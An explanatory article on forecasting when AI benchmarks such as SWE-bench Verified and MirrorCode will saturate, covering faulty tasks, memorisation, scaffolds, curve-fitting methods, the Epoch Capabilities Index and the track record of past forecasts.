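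Testing a model can also be expensive. The leaderboard gives a model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, or 90 in all. If every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $23,000. At $2,600 per attempt, it would cost $234,000.

Falling prices should help, but it is unclear how quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $2,600 run would cost about $200 a year later. But newer models are not always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that, on the same MirrorCode tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1, while GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5.

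### The last few programs

Small MirrorCode programs, such as one that generates unique identifiers, are now easy for every model tested. Every model has failed on a few others, and on four of the 25 programs no run passed even 99% of the tests. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

The four hardest programs largely determine when MirrorCode will reach a high threshold. A score of 90% on the full set requires solving 23 of the 25 programs. Models have solved 17 and nearly solved another four. A model that solved all 21 of these would still need two of the four hardest. The speed at which models went from 30% to 56% is weak evidence of when that will happen, because they made those gains on easier programs.

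Size is only a rough guide to how long the hardest programs will take. Clark lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, more than Pkl, but it just selects and reorders columns in a table, so the figure probably covers the larger package it belongs to. Reports also differ on how models did on the largest programs. The Decoder says no model solved any of the large tasks, while the paper, as quoted by Clark, counts Pkl among the successes. Both may be right if Pkl is not in the Large group, or if the paper counts a near-perfect run as a success, as it does with gotree.

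This wide range of difficulty is deliberate. It keeps the benchmark useful for longer but makes its saturation harder to date, because a forecaster has to guess how models will do on programs far larger than any they have finished.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark's annotators estimated an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix 91% of its 500 bugs within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Progress slowed at around 80%, seemingly because of faulty tasks, although a forecaster might expect a benchmark with so few large tasks to go quickly from half solved to fully solved.

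### How many SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty?

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a bug and tries to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix removes the bug without breaking the rest of the software. The tests come from the project's history and were written alongside one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works just as well.

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five public entries had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 suggested that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

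OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

About 49 of these had tests that were too narrow, requiring details the description didn't mention. In one, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name will fail. About 26 others had tests that were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other problems.

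If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but any flaws in them don't affect this figure much, because o3 could solve those tasks consistently.

In February, a forecaster could reasonably have decided that the benchmark had a ceiling of about 84% and that no model would ever reach 90%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, just below its predecessor's 80.9%. A prompt that asked for more tool use and more care with edge cases raised this only to 81.4%.

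By April, Anthropic had reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview.

### How could a model score above the ceiling?

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on 500 tasks means it solved about 470. Even if those included all 418 tasks that the audit had not found to be flawed, the model must also have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones, so some flawed tasks were evidently still possible to pass.

There were earlier signs that scores could exceed 84%. OpenAI's audit reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Adding those to the 418 gives 449, or about 90%. Together, the top ten public entries that Dong and colleagues studied had solved 91% of the tasks.

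One explanation is that models had memorized the answers. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short hint about the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and the file it belonged to, and quoted a comment beside it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details from both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier. All three had clearly seen at least some of the tasks in training.

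Memory especially helps on a flawed task, because a model may need only one detail missing from the description. In a task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the fix, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and it passed. It had not necessarily memorised the fix, since a programmer who knew Django's release notes could have had the same idea.

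But earlier models had also seen this code, and their scores had stalled near 81%, so exposure to the answers does not by itself explain the jump to 93.9%. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, says that the gains persisted when Anthropic filtered out tasks that showed signs of memorisation, however strict the filter. The model also beat Opus 4.6 on related tests, scoring 77.8% to 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and 59.0% to 27.1% on a version with images. These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was a much better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence about the flawed tasks, because a filter for memorised solutions could miss a model that remembered only a function's name.

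Mythos Preview may also have passed some flawed tests through skill. A model that is good at following a project's naming conventions will sometimes choose the name that a narrow test requires. A thorough model may also fix bugs close to the one described, as a wide test requires. These abilities are useful in a programmer, but the benchmark was not designed to measure them.

The audit may also have been too harsh. OpenAI's reviewers described the flaws as making a task "extremely difficult or impossible", and the 84% figure comes from counting all the flawed tasks as impossible. Brand and Denain had earlier reviewed tasks that none of five leading entries could solve, which should have been at least as likely to be flawed. They judged only 35% of them invalid, even though they say they were deliberately strict. Experts evidently disagree about how much a description can leave out before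 a task becomes unfair.

The evidence rules out 84% as a hard limit, but it doesn't show how many of the roughly 52 flawed tasks Mythos Preview passed through memory and how many through skill. Finding out would require examining the model's solutions to those tasks one by one and, ideally, running it on versions with repaired tests. Brand and Denain's older, rougher estimate of a 90% to 95% ceiling matched the scores better than the later audit did, although the audit was larger and more thorough.

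### SWE-bench Pro

Much the same thing happened on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. An automated pipeline flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, while human reviewers identified 249. Treating all of these as impossible again gives a ceiling that models had already passed:

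| Benchmark and audit | Faulty tasks | Implied ceiling | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | about 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's pipeline | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's reviewers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% |

Faults don't all lower scores. Some of SWE-bench Pro's tests were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed, according to The Decoder. Others rejected correct work, as when a description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The number of broken tasks therefore doesn't give a ceiling unless the audit also says which way each fault pushes the score. (Even sound tests leave open whether a project would accept the code, and METR (2026) asked maintainers to judge that separately.)

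An audit is still useful before anyone forecasts a date, because it shows how much of the remaining gap might never close. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to provide this information consistently. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although its *SWE-bench Verified* page still quotes the earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

### Sudden gains

Progress on SWE-bench Verified averaged one point a month before Mythos Preview added 13 points at once. APEX-SWE, which tests software work such as connecting systems, had a similar jump. In June 2026 the four best earlier models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 65.5%, which Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls the largest jump it had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. The gain is too large to be noise, since the margins of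 error were about six points either way. In both cases, a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have given much too late a date.

Outsiders can rarely tell what caused such a jump. The company may have trained its model on similar tasks. Software suits this kind of training because a computer can check the results automatically and a model can practise on a very large number of problems. Almost any open-source command-line program could become an exercise like those in MirrorCode. Epoch AI has also published 22 of MirrorCode's 25 target programs, along with the scaffold, which makes such practice easier. If models began to do much better on the published programs than on the three private ones, that would suggest targeted training, but a comparison with only three programs can detect only a large difference.

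Scores can also jump without any change to the model. Brand and Denain found that a good scaffold could raise SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 20%. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% with a different public scaffold. The gap was wider for a version of DeepSeek R1, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in its developer's report.

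Evaluators improve their scaffolds too. In February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models, and its graph now shows only the newer results by default. This avoids a false jump in the trend but shortens the record forecasters can use.

A measure of general progress only partly predicts gains on software benchmarks. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering. A forecaster who correctly predicted when a model would reach 166 on the general index could still be wrong about when a software benchmark would saturate.

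### Which of these problems affect other benchmarks?

Any fixed set of questions can contain faulty tasks, as MMLU does, or be contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination*, another summary from the same website, reports that Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, out of its report on Mythos Preview because a large share of the images had been in the training data. The company couldn't measure the effect because it couldn't easily write equivalent new questions.

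Anthropic was able to check whether memorization had inflated its models' scores on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Most of the questions had been in the training data, so Anthropic tested the models on 100 altered ones. All the models scored slightly higher on the altered questions, which suggests that memorization had barely raised the original scores. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a benchmark will saturate early because its questions were in the training data.

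Strict scoring and inference budgets matter wherever a task has many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in the best of its ten attempts. That attempt would count as a failure if the institute reported only complete attacks. Results on this test also vary considerably with the inference budget, according to the same article.

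Scaffolds also affect any benchmark in which a model uses tools, and the first reasoning models caused sudden gains in mathematics. Fewer benchmarks have software's very long tail of difficulty. On a chemistry exam, each question needs one answer, extra time helps only up to a point, and no question takes a thousand times as much work as another. Mathematics is becoming more like software in this respect as benchmark builders turn to problems that no human has solved. Nobody knows beforehand how much work such a problem will take, or whether it has a solution.

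## Can a saturation date be calculated from past scores?

A forecaster can calculate a saturation date from just two past scores, but has to choose a ceiling and a shape for the curve. Choices that fit the early scores about equally well can give dates more than a year apart. More elaborate methods use other evidence, such as how long the tasks take people or how models score on other benchmarks. This evidence makes some of the choices less arbitrary, but every method still assumes that progress will continue at a predictable rate.

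### Fitting an S-curve

Frontier scores tend to rise slowly at first, speed up, and slow down again near the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that scores generally follow this S-shape over time. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *s*(*t*) is the frontier score at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

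ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is the *logit* of the score, measured against the ceiling. A forecaster can calculate the logit of each past score, draw a line through the results, and see when the line reaches the logit of the target.

Take an invented benchmark on which the best models score 10% at launch, 20% after six months and 35% after twelve. With a ceiling of 100%, the three logits are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.62. A line through the first and last rises by 0.132 a month. A score of 90% has a logit of 2.20, which is 4.39 above the starting point, so the line gets there in 4.39 / 0.132, or about 33 months. (With more scores, a forecaster would fit the line to all of them.)

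The date changes a great deal if the ceiling is lower:

| Assumed ceiling | Curve at month 6 (actual score 20%) | Curve at month 18 | Curve at month 24 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.7% | 54% | 72% | Month 33 |
| 93% | 19.8% | 53% | 70% | Month 41 |
| 90% | 19.8% | 53% | 69% | Never |
| 60% | 20.8% | 47% | 54% | Never |

All four curves pass exactly through the first and last scores and within a point of the middle one. On a 500-task benchmark, the sampling error on a score of 20% is about 1.8 points, so the data fit a ceiling of 60% about as well as one of 100%. Another year of scores would probably rule out a 60% ceiling, but it would not separate the other three curves, which are still within four points of one another at month 24. Two years after launch, the forecaster might still not know whether models will reach 90% in nine months or never reach it.

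The formula shows why early scores say so little about the ceiling. While the score is far below *L*, the curve is almost exactly an exponential:

s(t) ≈ L · exp(−kt₀) · exp(kt)

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product *L* · exp(−*kt*₀). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same product, and so the same early scores. The ceiling has little noticeable effect on the curve until growth slows, around halfway up. Until then, a forecaster needs another source for the ceiling, such as an audit of the tasks, and audits of SWE-bench Verified gave conflicting results.

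Sampling error in the scores matters less here. Assuming a 100% ceiling, the forecast saturation date would be month 35 if the last score had been 33% instead of 35%, and month 32 if it had been 37%.

### Other curves through the same scores

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so it takes as long to go from half the ceiling to 90% of it as from 10% to half. Scores need not behave this way. The Gompertz curve, which researchers often use for growth that tails off gradually, rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then takes longer to approach it:

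s(t) = L · exp(−b · exp(−ct))

A Gompertz curve drawn through the same first and last scores, with the same ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% in month 47, 14 months later than the logistic. It gives 21.1% at month 6, which is also within the sampling error. A straight line reaches 90% in month 38, but it can't be right for long because it passes 100% about five months later.

Krakauer compared how well these three shapes fit the best scores from five real benchmarks. He used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. A lower value is better, and differences of less than about two usually mean little. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition-level ones.

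| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3, so the data give hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. Yet on the invented benchmark, choosing one over the other changed the predicted saturation date by more than a year. These records also cover several years and most of the range of scores, far more than a forecaster has soon after a benchmark's launch.

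The straight line ranks first on GSM8K and MATH, and would probably do even better under a stricter comparison. Krakauer's S-curves have four parameters each, and he fitted them to between seven and ten points. With so few points, the ordinary AIC penalizes complicated curves too little, and the standard correction for small samples would put the straight line first on at least four of the five benchmarks. The frontier scores on one benchmark are usually too few to show which curve they follow, so this result doesn't mean that scores will rise in a straight line until they hit 100%.

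### Using the length of the tasks

A forecaster can get the shape of the curve from the tasks themselves. Suppose a model completes every task that takes a person less than some length *h*, its time horizon, and fails every longer one. Its score is then simply the share of tasks shorter than *h*. If the lengths are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, that share is:

s = Φ((log₂ h − μ) / σ)

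Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The median task has a length of 2 to the power *μ*, and *σ* measures the spread of the lengths in doublings. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, log₂ *h* grows by 1/*d* a month, and the score over time becomes:

s(t) = Φ((t − t₅₀) / (σd))

where *t*₅₀ is the month in which the horizon reaches the median task. This is another S-curve, and its width depends only on *σd*, the spread of the tasks multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 × *σd* months.

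On the invented benchmark, this curve gives almost the same date as the logistic, month 34. Its advantage is that the forecaster can measure both parts of the width separately, before models score well. People can estimate how long each task would take them, which gives *σ*, and the doubling time comes from research on other tasks. Ho and colleagues put it at four to five months. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, the invented scores imply a *σ* of about three doublings. With a median task of one hour, around two-thirds of the tasks would then take people between 7.5 minutes and eight hours.

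If people's estimates of task length spanned five doublings instead, the scores would have risen faster than the method allows, and the forecaster would have to decide whether to trust the scores or the estimates. Extending the scores predicts saturation in month 34, while starting from 35% at month 12 and using the estimated task lengths predicts it in about month 50.

A real model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping from 100% to 0% at its time horizon. If this decline also follows a cumulative normal curve, with a spread of *τ* doublings, the score curve keeps its shape and √(*σ*² + *τ*²) replaces *σ*. With *σ* at 3 and *τ* at 2, the combined spread is 3.6 doublings, so scores take 20% longer to rise from 10% to 90%.

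The forecaster can also check the method as new scores come in, because the second half of the curve should mirror the first if the horizon grows steadily. If the climb from 50% to 90% takes longer than the climb from 10% to 50%, the forecaster can't tell from the scores alone whether progress has slowed, the benchmark has more very long tasks than a lognormal distribution predicts, or some tasks are faulty.

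SWE-bench Verified shows how badly the method can go wrong. Its annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix almost all of its bugs in less than four hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours. The simple version of the method would therefore predict a score close to 100%, but the model scored 80.8%.

Faulty tasks probably explain part of the gap. Another part may come from the groups timing people with different levels of familiarity with the code. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside engineers on tasks from maintaining METR's software. If SWE-bench is similar, a bug that takes someone familiar with the code an hour could take an outsider ten hours, which is close to Opus 4.6's time horizon. A forecaster who takes task lengths from one kind of person and the time horizon from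 the other could be wrong by more than three doublings, or over a year of progress.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, as MirrorCode's results showed. The method is weakest on the benchmarks with the longest tasks. A lognormal curve fitted to 200 tasks is a poor guide to the longest five, which may determine when models reach a high threshold.

### Pooling many benchmarks

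A single benchmark provides few scores, but there are a great many scores across all benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put them on one scale with a formula that resembles the logistic curve but has no date in it:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

*C* is an AI model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is high when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model solve many more of them. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low slope and takes longer to saturate.

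They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. This overlap lets the method compare models that have no benchmark in common, such as an old model and a new one that each share a benchmark with a third model.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

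The calculation doesn't use release dates, but when the researchers plotted the capability of each new leading model against its release date, capability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A saturation date follows from this trend. If frontier capability is *C*₀ today and grows by *g* a year, models will reach a target score *s*\* after this many years:

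t* = (D + (1/α) · ln(s* / (1 − s*)) − C₀) / g

Putting the straight-line trend into the scoring formula gives a logistic curve again, with steepness *k* = *αg*. Pooling bases this steepness on far more data, because the rate *g* is estimated from every benchmark and the slope *α* from all the models tested on this one, including those well behind the frontier.

The invented benchmark's scores rose at a rate that corresponds to a slope of about 2.9. With that slope, a starting score of 35% at month 12 and a trend of 0.55 units a year, models again reach 90% in month 33. The confidence interval on the trend gives a range from month 29 to month 38. Changing the slope moves the date even more, to month 27 if the slope is 4 and month 43 if it is 2.

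### Where pooling helps and where it doesn't

The slope and difficulty are hardest to estimate for new benchmarks, which people most want to forecast. If every model scores close to zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, where a benchmark that is slightly too hard looks much like one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make saturation dates based on those estimates too late.

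Pooling doesn't reveal the ceiling either, because the formula assumes that scores can rise to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can stop them earlier. Pooling also doesn't show how scores approach the top. They found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well as the S-curve in cross-validation, which tests a formula on data left out of the fit. On the invented benchmark, replacing the logistic curve with a straight line moved the saturation date by five months.

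One number also can't fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains 81% of the variation in scores on average, but it fits some benchmarks badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The saturation date of such a benchmark depends partly on which company is ahead. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may be better in these cases.

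They also tested their method by extending the trend for a year from the start of September 2024, using only the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because companies began releasing reasoning models that month. They had deliberately chosen the date as close to the worst case. The result is useful evidence, but it comes from one test over one year, and they forecast the capability of the best models, not when any benchmark would saturate.

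A modest error in the estimated rate of progress can produce a large error in the predicted date. In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for a change in the trend and found one in spring 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability a year. A benchmark that needed one more unit would take almost three years to saturate at the old rate and about a year and a half at the new one.

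Forecasters could revise their dates when the trend changes, if they notice soon enough. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration, so a forecaster would need other evidence before moving a date earlier.

### Reading a date from the Epoch Capabilities Index

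The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with up-to-date results and a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark, showing the score it expects from a model at each ECI value. A forecaster can find the ECI at which this curve passes 90%, then estimate when the best models will reach that value.

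Epoch AI fitted the frontier trend in September 2026 and found that the best ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a benchmark's curve passes 90% at an ECI of 170, the trend line puts that score at the start of January 2027.

Epoch AI also gives a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next model to take the lead. The top of that interval reached 170 in August 2026. The bottom will be at about 166 in January 2027, and if it keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach 170 around April. A reasonable range for the saturation date is therefore about eight months.

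That range assumes that the forecaster knows exactly where the benchmark's curve passes 90%. If scores rise 14 points a year, each point of error in the curve moves the date by about 26 days, so a five-point error moves it by more than four months. An error that large seems quite possible for a new benchmark with few scores.

The frontier also moves in steps. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and none of the models that Epoch AI lists up to mid-August beat it. By then the trend line had risen to 164.5, so the actual frontier was about seven weeks behind the trend. That gap was well within the prediction interval, but even an accurate trend can't give a date to the week, because a benchmark saturates when a company releases a good enough model, and the timing of a release depends on more than capability.

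A change in the trend would cause a much larger error. GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher. At 6 points a year, the same gain would have taken more than three years. By this comparison, the miss in September 2024 looks larger than it does in Ho and colleagues' own test. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has since updated the index and now starts the older trend at GPT-4, leaving out the weaker models released just before it.

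### Predicting scores from training compute

Researchers were predicting benchmark scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, before these pooled scales existed. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that scores are moderately predictable from compute but especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues also cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that predictability depends on how a benchmark is scored, which is consistent with the effect of all-or-nothing scoring on software benchmarks.

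A forecaster first fits an S-curve to scores against the logarithm of training compute to estimate how much compute a score of 90% requires. The forecaster then uses a separate forecast of how quickly companies will increase compute to estimate when they will reach that amount.

Its main weakness is that the amount of compute required keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimate that a given level of capability needs about six times less training compute each year, because algorithms and data improve. If a benchmark needs 100 times more compute than today's best model used, and companies increase compute fourfold a year, models would reach the target in 3.3 years from the added compute alone. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, they would reach it in less than a year and a half.

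The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models the researchers used to estimate the effect of compute. Companies also often don't disclose how much compute they used. A forecaster who only wants a date can avoid both problems by plotting scores against release dates, since that trend already includes the effects of more compute and better algorithms. But it doesn't account for changes such as companies running short of chips.

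### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a date-based forecast in 2025 after comparing six methods on 38 language models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. One such measure was a model's Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models.

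Apollo Research made its forecast in two steps, predicting Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating. This resembles reading a date from the ECI, with the Elo rating in place of the index. Apollo predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and that general-purpose models with low *elicitation* would score 54%. Low elicitation means that developers had made little effort to get the best out of a model, for instance with a better scaffold.

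The prediction for the best agents was about six points too high. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, a web page that tracks the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at the top in November 2025 with 80.9%. Some of the forecasters had expected the method's estimates to be too low, because it didn't account for recent gains from letting models think for longer.

Yet the forecast date was only about three months too early. Claude Mythos Preview raised the top score past 87% in April 2026. At the earlier pace of a point a month, that would have taken around six months. The forecast was close partly because of a jump that a smooth trend could not have predicted.

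The low-elicitation figure seems to have been much too low. Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, almost a year before the forecast date, scored 62.3% without a custom scaffold. If that counts as low elicitation, which is a matter of judgement, Apollo Research overestimated how much elicitation would matter, since it had predicted a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of agent.

Its earlier comparison of methods could not have revealed these errors, because it used a different set of benchmarks. A method that predicts leaderboard scores well may do worse on long software tasks, where people's preferences between chat answers are a less direct guide to performance. Scores also stalled at around 81%, and better data on Elo ratings would not have helped predict that.

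### Do trend lines need meaningful units?

All of these methods extend a line on a chart, and some critics think that benchmark scores are unsuitable for this. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks whose scores lack natural units. A higher score usually means a better model, and a score can record that models have passed a milestone. But a gain of ten points at one level may represent much more progress than ten points at another, because it depends on which tasks the authors happened to include. Lizka concludes that people should not extend trend lines on such charts. (The post adds that its author has no real background in benchmarking or statistics.)

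Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more problems than the last one, its score is 20 percentage points higher. The new model may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 problems required.

This objection matters less for saturation dates than for claims about progress towards human-level ability. A forecaster can correctly predict when models will score 90% without knowing what the score means. But the objection still affects how to make that prediction, because scores on an arbitrary mix of tasks may not follow a smooth curve.

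Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's tasks take people about ten minutes and the other 40% take about ten hours. As models master the short tasks, the score rises to about 60% and levels off. An S-curve fitted to the scores at that point would put the ceiling at about 60%. If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, models reach the long tasks more than two years after the short ones, and the score starts climbing again. A forecaster could predict this second rise from the task lengths, but not from the scores alone.

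Pooling benchmarks might smooth out such irregularities, since their gaps differ. Lizka doubts that this works well, because benchmark builders tend to create similar tests, so 20 benchmarks may amount to about three independent ones. Lewis argues that even the ECI lacks real units, because its intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. A different shape could fit the data about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. Epoch AI accepts that an ECI value means nothing by itself, but treats equal differences between values as equal gains in capability.

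The pooled scale could forecast benchmark scores even if it doesn't measure capability correctly. There is some evidence that it predicts results outside the benchmarks used to build it. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark with enough data.

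That evidence is about models that already exist. Forecasting a date also requires the trend to stay straight, and whether it looks straight depends on the units. Stretching the top of the scale makes the same past scores curve upwards, while compressing it makes them appear to slow down. Each version can match the scores so far but give a different date. The practical argument for the ECI is that its frontier has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, but two years is a short record, and the line had a different slope before then.

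Lewis doubts that the index's acceleration in 2024 was entirely real. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, and they emphasized mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones. The index could therefore have sped up partly because the tests changed. METR's time horizon sped up around the same time, but Lewis thinks it may have the same flaw, because its harder tasks also seem to separate models more sharply than its easy ones.

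If Lewis is right, a forecaster's best response is to take the benchmark's slope and the rate of progress from the same period. The speed at which scores rise depends on the product of the two. Taking both from recent data gives a sensible answer whether models or tests caused the change, because an error in one tends to cancel an error in the other. If the forecaster combines a slope typical of older benchmarks with the faster recent trend, the errors no longer tend to cancel, and the predicted saturation date for a steep new benchmark would be too late.

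## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

Human forecasters can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a batch of faulty tasks. They have underestimated scores more often than they have overestimated them, and their largest errors have been underestimates of progress in mathematics. Forecasts for the coming year have usually been more accurate than longer-range ones, though a few were proved wrong within weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, several forecasters expected scores a few months before models reached them.

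### Steinhardt's forecasts, 2021 to 2023

The Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts that he had commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Their first-year predictions compare with the results as follows:

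| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025.

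The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the forecasts' target date. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that charged about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, also gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% in 2026. Models reached that score in 2022.

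In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had done slightly better than he had. The MMLU result was again far outside the range forecast by Hypermind's forecasters, even though they had an extra month. Their median in July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

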